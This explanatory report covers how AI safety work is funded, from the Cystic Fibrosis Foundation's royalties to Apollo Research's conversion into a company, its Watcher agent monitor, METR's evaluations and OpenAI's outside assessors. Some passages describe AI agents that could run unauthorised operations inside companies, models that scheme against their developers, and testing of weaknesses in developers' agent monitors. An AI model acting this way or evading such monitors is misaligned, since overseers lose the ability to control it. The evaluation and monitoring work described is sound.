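Venture philanthropists pay researchers' salaries at the start in return for a share of any commercial success. They may release further payments when the research reaches certain results, called milestones. Their share may be royalties, which are a percentage of later sales, or equity, which is part-ownership of a company. If the work succeeds, the charity gets money back for other grants, and private investors can take over the project.

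### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Vertex

The best-known success comes from medicine. Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Scientists supported by the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, discovered its genetic cause in 1989, but nearly ten years later no treatment for that cause was in development. The median predicted age of survival was 32. The foundation says only two of the drug companies it approached returned its calls. In 2000 it gave an initial $40 million to the company Aurora Biosciences to search for drugs.

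Paul Negulescu, who directed cell biology at Aurora, called the request "unusual, unprecedented" in a 2015 Washington Post article, *Are risks worth the rewards when nonprofits act like venture capitalists?* Aurora usually worked for larger drug firms, not for patients. Vertex Pharmaceuticals later bought Aurora and continued the work. In 2012 US regulators approved ivacaftor, sold as Kalydeco, the first drug to treat the underlying cause of the disease. Its sales reached $371 million in 2013, according to the Associated Press's *Foundation sells $3.3B in Vertex drug royalties* (2014).

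In November 2014 the foundation sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion to Royalty Pharma, a firm that buys the income from established drugs. The foundation kept a claim to half the royalties if Vertex's annual sales passed $5.8 billion, according to ChemDiv's *Royalty Pharma tops its record-setting $3.3B deal with CF Foundation*. In 2020 it sold that claim too, for $575 million and a possible $75 million more.

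The size of the return depends on which spending one compares with the $3.3 billion.

| Spending | Amount | 2014 sale as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Ivacaftor alone | $75M | 44 |
| All awards to Vertex | $150M | 22 |
| Investments in all drug companies | $450M | 7 |

The first amount comes from *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model*, the second from Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion*, and the third from Philanthropy Roundtable's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation*. The last row is the fairest guide for another funder, because in 2000 nobody knew which company would succeed. Its sevenfold return is still excellent, about 22 percent a year if the average dollar was invested for ten years.

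The case that the money made a difference is unusually strong. Most companies had ignored the foundation's offer, so it is hard to argue that one of them was about to do the work anyway. Preston Campbell, who later led the foundation, described what it contributed besides money in *Proceedings of 2nd Annual Charles River World Congress* (2018). Researchers tested compounds on airway cells from patients who had received lung transplants, and shared their tools freely. Academic experts helped the companies. The foundation's network of clinics and register of patients made clinical trials easier to run.

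The basic science was also in place by then. Someone quoted in the Washington Post article advised charities that venture philanthropy "is probably not right for you" if they still need to solve a science problem. By that test, a monitor for coding agents is a reasonable candidate, since the methods work on current models and the remaining problems are largely engineering. Agent foundations seems to still need basic science, as cystic fibrosis research did before 1989.

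### The dispute over the price

Kalydeco cost roughly $300,000 a year per patient in the United States. Common Dreams' *As Health Nonprofit Cashes In, Cystic Fibrosis Drug Remains Unaffordable for Most* (2014) reported that critics worried other medical charities would copy the deal and its conflict of interest. A charity that speaks for patients should want a low price, but it earns more from a high price if it owns royalties. A commentary reprinted by the charity Reverse Rett called the arrangement a tax-exempt loophole, because the foundation used tax-exempt donations to help a private company that could charge whatever it liked.

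The foundation replied by pointing to what the money could do. In the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2014) announcement, its chief executive at the time, Robert Beall, said the sale would "supercharge" its efforts to help patients live longer and to find a cure. Vertex also developed further drugs with the foundation's support, including for people with the most common mutations. This does little for patients who can't get the drug, but having an expensive drug may still be better than having none.

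*Ideation and implementation* makes a more practical criticism, that the foundation didn't seek limits on drug prices when it sold its rights. Two charities that develop drugs for poorer countries, the Medicines for Malaria Venture and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, have negotiated affordable prices with companies several times, but their drugs had already passed much of their testing, which gave the charities bargaining power. In 2000 hardly anyone wanted the foundation's money, and demanding a price cap might have lost it Aurora as well. By 2014 it had already given Vertex most of the help Vertex would need. The best time to ask for such terms was probably in between, whenever the company needed another payment.

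Few other charities have had comparable results. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania studied a network of patient groups and found that just over 10 percent reported investing in for-profit companies, according to Penn LDI, the university's institute for health economics. One of the researchers, McCoy, had not measured how often those investments succeed, but his impression was of "a lot of singles and doubles" and few home runs. A funder of alignment research should therefore not expect to match the $3.3 billion, which is the best result so far.

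### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether AI models scheme, or hide their real aims. It started in May 2023 with grants from Open Philanthropy and others. Another charity, Rethink Priorities, was its fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing donations on its behalf. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, its chief executive, Hobbhahn (2023), wrote that Apollo was $1.4 million short of its first-year budget and could use $7 million to $10 million more. He would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money. He said that Apollo might sell audits or interpretability tools, but warned of "obvious perverse incentives" if it tried to maximise profits from them.

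In January 2026 Apollo left its sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Apollo Research (2026) gave two main reasons. Demand for its tests and research was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit, and safety work needed to grow a lot, which would be easier with investors' money. Apollo also wanted to build a new product, a monitor for coding agents.

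The venture capital firm 50Y led the first investment round, and investors offered more than Apollo was willing to take. The charitable funder Macroscopic Ventures also invested. Apollo didn't announce how much it had raised.

The new company needed code, data and other intellectual property that belonged to the nonprofit. Apollo hired an outside firm to value these assets and paid the nonprofit the assessed price. Apollo hadn't decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but planned to spend its remaining money on the same mission, for example by helping other people develop tests for AI models. Apollo also said it had told its charitable funders all along that it might become a company, which would at least have given them a chance to object.

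Apollo reserved two board seats, the third and the sixth, for "mission directors", who must be independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress and once worked at OpenAI. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote him. On a board of six, the other four could outvote both mission directors. Apollo didn't announce any veto power for them, though it said it was working on further safeguards.

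Investors only partly replaced grants. Apollo's governance work, which includes advising governments, and some of its research still depend partly on grants. This seems sensible, because no customer will pay for a plan to help governments prepare for a loss of control over AI. It also means that charities now give money to a company with shareholders.

### Whether grants or investors came first

Apollo was one of several AI safety organisations to attract investors, but they didn't all start with grants.

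| Organisation | Main work | Who paid first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tests for scheming, agent monitoring | Charities | Investors from January 2026, with some grants continuing |
| Elicit | AI research assistant | Charities, through Ought | Separate company with investors in 2023 |
| Luthien | Tools for controlling coding agents | Charities and individual donors | For-profit company in early 2026 |
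| Gray Swan | Attacks on AI systems to find weaknesses | Unclear | Company that sells security testing |
| Goodfire | Interpretability | Investors | Larger investment rounds and paying customers |

Ought, a charity that received grants from Open Philanthropy, studied whether people could answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, the idea behind iterated distillation and amplification. It then built Elicit, a program that finds and summarises scientific papers, and in 2023 made it a separate public benefit corporation with about $9 million from investors. The grants led to a useful product, but AI companies haven't adopted the method Ought set out to study.

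Luthien became a for-profit company mainly to move faster. In early 2026 it joined Seldon Lab, a programme for AI safety start-ups that accepts only for-profit organisations. It also complained that grants arrived too slowly for the coding-agent market, and it was still waiting for US tax authorities to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible. It dealt with earlier donors one at a time. The company had no property to buy from Luthien's nonprofit, because the founders had assigned their work directly to the company. Its charter allows for a director with a special duty to the mission, but it has put off appointing one. For now the founders keep control through shares with seven votes each and have signed pledges to the mission, so protection of the mission depends mainly on their good intentions.

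Gray Swan's founders came from Carnegie Mellon University, where they had studied how to attack and defend AI models. Academic research of this kind usually depends on grants, but funding research is different from a charity starting the organisation and later handing it over to private investors.

Unlike Apollo, Goodfire was a company from the start. It raised $7 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2025, and announced another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That brought the total to $209 million, according to Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*. Anthropic contributed $1 million in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

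Later in 2026, OpenAI looked into buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's models had caused security breaches that summer. Goodfire declined, reportedly because its managers thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers.

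Goodfire's funding shows that by 2024 investors would pay for interpretability without a charity going first, at least when a company presented it as a product. Earlier grants weren't necessarily wasted, since researchers outside AI companies had spent years on the subject and Goodfire could draw on what they published. But a foundation considering a new interpretability grant now has to explain why investors wouldn't fund the work.

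### Hobbhahn's argument for safety products

Hobbhahn explained the change in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay published alongside Apollo's announcement. By AGI he means AI that can automate safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take an expert six months or longer. He argues that some tools make such systems safer and can also earn a profit. If that is right, investors could pay for part of the work that charities now support.

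He sets several conditions. The tool should speed up safety more than it speeds up AI in general, and there should be a clear reason to expect it to help with much more capable models. It should make agents safer to use. Improving it for customers should also improve it for its most serious purpose. It also has to make money.

The condition about customers is the hardest to meet. A bank wants to know whether an agent has leaked its data, while a safety researcher wants to know whether the agent is hiding its goals. Hobbhahn expects the two problems to overlap in some fields, including interpretability, security and the monitoring of agents. A company with a well-calibrated monitor can adapt it to new kinds of failure. Controls that stop a dishonest employee from reaching sensitive files can also stop a misaligned model. Common problems also give a company far more data to learn from than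 rare ones.

All this assumes that future AI systems will resemble present ones. Hobbhahn expects systems that can automate AI research to be larger versions of today's models, with some advances in memory and learning. He concedes that his argument shouldn't persuade anyone who thinks safety depends on theoretical breakthroughs. He also thinks that theoretical research and most governance work should stay outside for-profit companies.

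He has two arguments for mission-driven companies. Automated safety research could soon use $10 million to $100 million of computing power, and he guesses that venture capitalists would supply that much money faster than foundations would. He also doubts that ordinary companies would do the work well or soon, because people who understand the most serious risks mostly work at nonprofits or frontier developers, and a company that waits for customers to complain will react too late to a catastrophe.

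Hobbhahn considered monitoring the clearest case but admitted that this had "not yet been verified in practice". He also said he was tempted by motivated reasoning. A company can defend almost any choice of profit over safety by arguing that more money will let it do more for safety later.

### Objections beneath the essay

One commenter, who was also thinking of building a monitor, asked whether a "safety monitor" was just a tool that makes AI more reliable for business. The capabilities team of a company that cared only about money may well build the same thing. The commenter also worried that automated safety research could mostly make AI more capable.

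The reply from Apollo's side accepted that good monitors would make commercial AI more useful, but argued that this would do little to advance the most capable models, because developers already have hundreds of employees working on that full-time. The commenter answered that those employees aren't all working on monitors, and that more useful AI makes it more profitable to develop new models. Neither side quantified the harm from faster capabilities progress, which was also the least certain input in the earlier estimate of a monitor's value.

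Another commenter objected from the opposite direction, arguing that a founder who starts from the problem of AGI and works backwards will probably fail to find customers, since successful start-ups often change their product at least once. The commenter's advice was to build whatever sells and return to safety with more money and staff. This is good business advice, but it is very close to the reasoning that Hobbhahn warned against. A charity has no reason to pay for the years before the return to safety, since an ordinary start-up could do that part with investors' money.

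Someone else asked why Apollo had become a public benefit corporation, since the head of an ordinary company can also defend choices that reduce profit as good for the long run, and the unusual legal form may put off investors. A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, replied that no investor had seemed to care when it raised its first round, and thought the same was true of Theorem Labs. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that a mission clause does little to deter early investors, perhaps because it constrains the company so little.

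### Apollo's results in 2026

In February 2026 Apollo introduced its monitor, Watcher, together with Tailscale, a networking software company. By the autumn Apollo claimed in *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* that Watcher was checking trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) a month for fast-growing AI firms and multinational companies. Any business can now sign up online. There is clearly some demand, but Apollo hasn't announced revenue or profit, so it isn't known whether the product meets Hobbhahn's condition that it make money.

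A version called Watcher Live blocks dangerous actions before an agent can carry them out. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* claims that it catches 93 percent of serious failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of harmless actions, and adds 3 to 5 percent to the cost of running the agent. These are the company's own figures. If one action in a thousand were seriously dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the monitor would catch 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and might block almost 1,000 harmless ones. Engineers may accept that if each wrongly blocked action delays them by only a few seconds.

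It is harder to tell whether Watcher makes more capable AI safer. Apollo's advertising features the failures customers fear, such as leaked passwords and deleted code. Research has certainly informed the product. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* describes how the team tuned Watcher using its studies of tens of thousands of coding sessions and more than 40 kinds of failure. Hobbhahn's argument also requires that lessons from customers inform research on scheming.

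The best sign of this is Apollo's work on the developers' own monitors. In 2026 it ran pilots to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for deciding which actions a coding agent may take and in OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI is working with Apollo to fix the weaknesses Apollo found. A team that builds a commercial monitor is probably better at attacking one, but Apollo might have had the same skill from its research alone. It doesn't appear to have published a case in which a customer's data led to a discovery about scheming.

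The market also seems to have developed faster than Hobbhahn expected, since he thought it would take years without mission-driven founders. Irregular (2025), which tests models for cyber risks and is one of his own examples, had already raised $80 million and was earning millions a year, with OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. In May 2026 White Circle, which monitors the inputs and outputs of companies' AI systems, raised $11 million. Alice (2026), which began by tracking fraud and extremism online, announced $140 million in new funding in August and said its annual revenue was approaching $100 million.

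Those announcements are advertisements, and all three companies concentrate on misuse, security and unreliable products, whereas Apollo concentrates on scheming. The evidence therefore fits a weaker version of Hobbhahn's argument, in which investors will pay for general monitoring without help from charities, but monitoring for deceptive models may still depend on people who care about it for reasons other than profit.

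### Grants, loans and shares

A funder who expects private investors to follow can choose between several instruments. An organisation doesn't repay a plain grant, and repays a recoverable grant only if an agreed event happens, such as raising investment. Equity gives the funder shares, usually with a vote. Royalties, which the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation used, suit a product with clear sales and patents better than software that a team may rewrite every few months.

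Hobbhahn suggests another arrangement for researchers who don't yet know whether their work could become a product. A foundation or investor would pay for six months of exploration, and the money would convert into shares if the team then started a company or count as a donation if it started a nonprofit. He names a few programmes that come close, including Seldon Lab. But Luthien had to be a for-profit to enter Seldon Lab, so it had to choose before it had finished exploring. Researchers will probably decide to start a company if their income depends on it.

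A hypothetical start-up needs $2 million to develop a monitor. A foundation provides the money in exchange for 20 percent of the company, which values the company at $10 million. Later investors receive new shares, which reduces the foundation's stake to 10 percent (dilution). The company has a 5 percent chance of being bought for $300 million, and otherwise the shares are worth nothing.

Average return = 0.05 × 0.10 × $300 million = $1.5 million

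The foundation therefore loses $500,000 on average, compared with $2 million for a plain grant. The next table adds a 40 percent chance that the company raises private money, which would require it to repay a recoverable grant.

| Instrument | Average return on $2M | Average cost to the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grant | None | $2M |
| Recoverable grant | $0.8M | $1.2M |
| Convertible funding, if the team stays a nonprofit | None | $2M |
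| Convertible funding, if it becomes a company | $1.5M | $0.5M |
| Equity | $1.5M | $0.5M |

Equity has the lowest average cost before accounting for risk and delay. If the sale comes seven years later and the foundation discounts at 8 percent a year, the average return of $1.5 million is worth about $875,000 today, which raises the average cost to roughly $1.1 million. The foundation also has a 95 percent chance of getting nothing back. Even with twenty such stakes, it would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no sale, assuming the stakes succeed or fail independently.

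The foundation's willingness to accept the $500,000 loss also makes its money useful. An ordinary investor who agreed with these estimates would refuse the deal, so the company may get funding only because the foundation accepts a worse return. If the chance of a sale were 10 percent, the average return would be $3 million, and ordinary investors might well buy the shares. The foundation would make a profit but might do no good, because the company would exist without it. Apollo had more offers than it wanted, so the last charitable dollar in its round may have changed little except who owned the shares.

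Equity may still be worthwhile in a round that investors would fill, because it gives the foundation influence. A foundation with 20 percent of the votes could oppose a sale to a frontier developer or insist on a mission director. But dilution shrinks its share of the votes, so its influence will be smallest when the company is most valuable and the pressure to sell is greatest. A foundation that wants lasting influence should write it into the charter rather than rely on its shares.

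A charity can also keep what it has paid for and charge companies to use it. The Multiple Myeloma Research Foundation, which funds work on a blood cancer, spent tens of millions of dollars building a database of patient records. Drug companies pay subscriptions to analyse it and may owe royalties on any drug that results, according to HBS Kraft Accelerator's *Innovative Funding Models to Drive Cures* (2020). An AI safety charity could do the same with a large collection of agent failures, charging developers but not academics. It would have no shareholders to satisfy and could keep serving researchers without anyone's permission.

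### What can go wrong in a handoff

The most common danger is probably that a company drifts towards problems that pay better. Hobbhahn described two ways this could happen to a firm like his. Developers that buy its safety tests might also ask for tests of general ability and for training tasks, which earn more. Or there might be too few frontier developers to support the company, so it starts making products for ordinary businesses that have little to do with the original risk. In September 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face had put AI safety in the news, the newsletter Newcomer reported in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that the founders it spoke to mostly saw AI safety as a cybersecurity problem. Cybersecurity has more established customers with large budgets than research on deceptive models, which has few.

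A funder can check whether the company stays focused on the original problem by agreeing before the conversion how many people will work on it, then asking for the number each year. If the number falls, the funder can give its next grant to someone else. The funder can also keep paying for research that customers won't buy, as Apollo's funders do. But Apollo's research also improves Watcher, so a grant for research on monitors could raise the value of private investors' shares. The funder could limit this subsidy by requiring the company to publish the results or by taking shares in return.

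Companies that test AI models can also come to depend on the developers of those models. Anthropic is a shareholder in Goodfire, which has also had a team working inside OpenAI since November 2026. The blogger Zvi thought the OpenAI arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Apollo's home page displays praise from two senior people at OpenAI, whose models Apollo examines. Apollo also sells Watcher, which works with coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both developers have their own monitors, so Apollo now looks for faults in systems that compete with its product. None of this shows that either Goodfire or Apollo has softened or exaggerated a finding, but outsiders have less reason to trust a result if they can't see who paid for it and who could have stopped its publication.

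The charity can acquire a conflict of interest, as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation did. If a foundation owns a tenth of a monitoring company, it gains when governments require monitors and loses when somebody releases a good free one, which it may also be asked to fund. The simplest protection is to let people with no financial stake in the company make such funding decisions, or to hand the shares to a separate body that can sell them. Royalty Pharma's purchase removed most of the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's financial interest in Vertex's prices, though some remained until 2020.

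The remaining danger is that the charity sells its assets too cheaply, since the same people often run both the charity and the new company. An outside valuation, like the one Apollo commissioned, is a good safeguard against an obviously unfair price, but it is less reliable when nobody knows what the assets will be worth. Suppose donors spent $10 million on research, and a valuer puts the resulting code and data at $1 million because they are unlikely ever to earn much. If the company is later worth $300 million, the charity still has only its $1 million, though the valuer may have made no mistake.

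The price paid for a nonprofit's intellectual property may leave out much of the value that its staff take with them, including their skills, the nonprofit's reputation and its contacts at frontier developers. The nonprofit could avoid this problem by taking part of the price in shares, as OpenAI's nonprofit did when it kept a large stake in the company. M4K Pharma, the drug company that *Ideation and implementation* describes, goes further. A charity receives any profit from its licences, and the company plans to insist on affordable prices when it sells the rights. A foundation could write a similar condition into a grant for a safety tool, so that government testers and universities keep access at cost if the team becomes a company.

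## How dangerous-capability evaluations moved from charities into company practice

Apollo turned to investors and customers to pay for its growth. METR, probably the best-known nonprofit that tests AI models, has never taken money from an AI company, but the leading developers now run similar tests. It specialises in dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as aiding a cyberattack or acting autonomously. Like RLHF, these tests went from being used by a few alignment researchers to being used regularly by companies within about five years. Charities paid for a larger share of the early work than they did with RLHF, so this case is a better test of funding alignment research before companies adopt it.

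### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group in 2022, according to Business Standard. It was called ARC Evals at first because it belonged to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. In early 2023 it tested GPT-4 before release, along with an early version of Claude. The testers wanted to know whether GPT-4 could gather money and computing power and copy itself to new machines without help. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was bad at this, though the testers had not seen the final version.

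ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave its parent, and in December it became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to METR's *Updates*. Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that many people in AI safety assumed METR routinely saw new models before release, but that it appeared to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described the early tests as informal pilots and said that it had no formal agreement with any company. METR's *Featured Research* lists no model evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024, which fits this account.

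Testing became regular after that. The list has fifteen evaluations up to September 2026, and companies took part in twelve. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. Nine of the fifteen covered OpenAI models, five covered Anthropic models (two covered both), and none covered a Google model.

METR then began to assess whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and supervised those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small operation of their own without permission, but could not keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. The companies approved which private facts METR could publish. METR intends to repeat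 the assessment periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model, because a model can do harm inside a company before any customer uses it.

### What an evaluation measures

Evaluators start with a harm people fear, such as an agent that keeps itself running on rented computers without its owner's knowledge. They work out which abilities the harm would require and build tasks that test for them. They give the model tools, instructions and several attempts, because a poor setup can make a capable model look harmless. Then they compare its results with what skilled people can do, or with a capability level at which the developer has promised extra protection.

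In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research organisation Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents can finish some of these projects, which would take people weeks. Rebuilding a program is harmless, but the result indicates how much work an agent could do unaided. It may be too alarming, though, because agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment or predicting an opponent's actions.

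METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. It times skilled people on many tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h were four hours and k were 1, the model would complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. METR found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, according to METR's *Why donate?*

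Using such scores to infer how a model behaves at work is harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to learn much from them about untested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks they are becoming less accurate as researchers move from testing single models to testing groups of agents. But Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence, which comes from evaluations, that current models don't cheat on tasks to serve some long-term goal.

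### From thresholds to company policies and laws

A test result matters more if someone has decided in advance how to respond to it. In September 2023 METR set out the basic parts of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer names the capabilities that would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, tests for them regularly, and commits to having better safeguards before a model has those capabilities, or to stopping if the safeguards aren't ready.

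The developer has to leave a margin, since a model can improve between tests. Suppose a company wants new safeguards before any model reaches a time horizon of L hours, it tests every m months, and horizons double every d months. It should act when a test shows

Trigger = L / 2^(m/d)

If the limit is 40 hours, the company tests every three and a half months, and horizons double every seven months, the trigger is about 28 hours. If horizons doubled every four months, it would be about 22 hours. The trigger has to be lower still because the company also needs time to build the safeguards.

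Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind a week before METR's post. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, companies at a summit in Seoul signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include pledges to support outside testing. By February 2025, METR had listed policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and a later comparison covered twelve.

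Legislators adopted parts of the idea. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the European Union, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code describes when they need an independent assessment, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). The code is voluntary, though, and NPR describes outside evaluation under the AI Act as recommended but not required.

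Dangerous-capability evaluations clearly meet the definition of adoption used for the six agendas earlier, because frontier developers regularly run them before release. They were also adopted unusually quickly. They went from a new team in 2022 to the written policies of three frontier developers in about two years, while AI control took just under three years to go from its founding paper to regular use at one company.

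### What donors paid

METR tested GPT-4, became independent and published its policy idea on smaller gifts, before it announced a grant of roughly $17 million in October 2024. The grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by the conference organisation TED, and METR describes it as its first "institutional-scale" funding. METR's total contributions for 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC (2026), which is less than the Audacious grant alone, so part of the grant must belong to other years.

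| Period | METR's funding |
|---|---|
| 2022 to mid-2024 | Smaller gifts |
| October 2024 | About $17M through the Audacious Project |
| All of 2024 | $13.6M in contributions |
| Late 2025 | Sought about $5M for each area of work in 2026 |
| Six months to August 2026 | About $71M in commitments |

In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR was still seeking about $5 million for each of three areas of work, or $15 million in all. In 2026, donors committed nearly five times as much. The commitments may cover several years, so the $142 million may not be an annual budget.

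METR's partial list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, Longview Philanthropy's funds and the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving isn't on the list, but it funded evaluation research heavily in 2024, when companies were beginning to do it themselves. An October 2024 analysis on the LessWrong forum classified 68 percent of Coefficient's technical safety grants for the year so far, which came to about $28 million, as funding for evaluations and benchmarks. The full-year share may have been different, because Coefficient later reported a total of $46 million for technical safety research that year.

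Private investors have funded evaluators whose results customers can use directly. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do industry-specific work, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about thirty that year. A law firm will pay to know which model reads contracts best but has little reason to pay for a test of whether a model could run itself on stolen computers.

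METR now seems to lack people more than money. Barnes told Business Insider that METR had struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised. It had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Part of any further grant may therefore go towards competing with frontier developers for the same few researchers.

### What charity changed

Companies were already building their own tests. In May 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a proposal for evaluating models for extreme risks, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI had hired dozens of outside experts to probe GPT-4, and that October it announced a team to work on catastrophic risks. In March 2024 DeepMind reported tests of its Gemini models for persuasion, cybersecurity and self-copying. According to a correction to *AI companies aren't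 really using external evaluators*, outside testing groups also had access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and could turn its safety filters down or off.

A sceptic can therefore argue that charity changed little. Barnes learned this work at OpenAI and DeepMind and could have built the same tests there. A company that sells a powerful model has to know whether the model helps criminals, if only to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Governments also set up testing bodies soon afterwards, beginning with the UK's institute in November 2023.

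Supporters of philanthropic funding can cite company policies as evidence of its influence. METR says that it prototyped scaling safeguards to measured capabilities and that "many AI developers have since adopted policies built on this idea." That is a grantee's account of its own influence, but Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help when it published the first such policy. Anthropic wrote that policy while ARC Evals was developing the idea, so neither can claim full credit. Anthropic might have published something similar without outside help, but a nonprofit's proposal was probably easier for its competitors to copy than a rival's.

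The different parts of the practice therefore deserve different estimates. The speedups in this table are rough judgments.

| Part of the practice | Who else would have done it | Likely speedup from charity |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own capability tests | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already at work by 2023 | Zero to six months |
| Policies that tie safeguards to test results | Anthropic, or governments preparing for the summits | Six months to two years |
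| Published assessments by outsiders whom companies don't pay | Government institutes, with less freedom to publish | One to three years |

The value of earlier adoption also depends on whether companies keep the policies when they become expensive. A year of a policy that only makes a company publish results it would have collected anyway is worth much less than a year of one that would stop a release after a bad result.

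### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic originally promised in its policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026).

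The change to Anthropic's pledge to pause is easier to defend than it first looks. If one developer stops and the others don't, the most capable models will come from the companies that continued, and the pause may prevent little harm. But this was also true when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023. A pledge that lapses when competitors are close is weakest during a race, when a company is most tempted to release a model early.

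The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. METR has reviewed parts of those reports, including the section on models that automate AI research. So the evaluations that charities helped introduce have become more thorough since Anthropic dropped the pledge, but their results now commit the company to less.

Outside evaluators also get little time for testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who sits on Apollo's board, blamed the companies' bargaining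 power and called for laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

### OpenAI's four agreements

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made outside testing a political issue. OpenAI asked two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood to investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they found less reliable than that of human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

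In September Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before the assessors published their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

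OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Task | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can talk to and may withhold information for security or to protect intellectual property |
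| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour | Not announced | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

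None of this gives assessors the same access as employees. Transluce, a nonprofit, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level'" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She said talking to employees helps outsiders find out what they have missed. Zvi welcomed the agreements as valuable work that OpenAI took on voluntarily, but noted that none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal.

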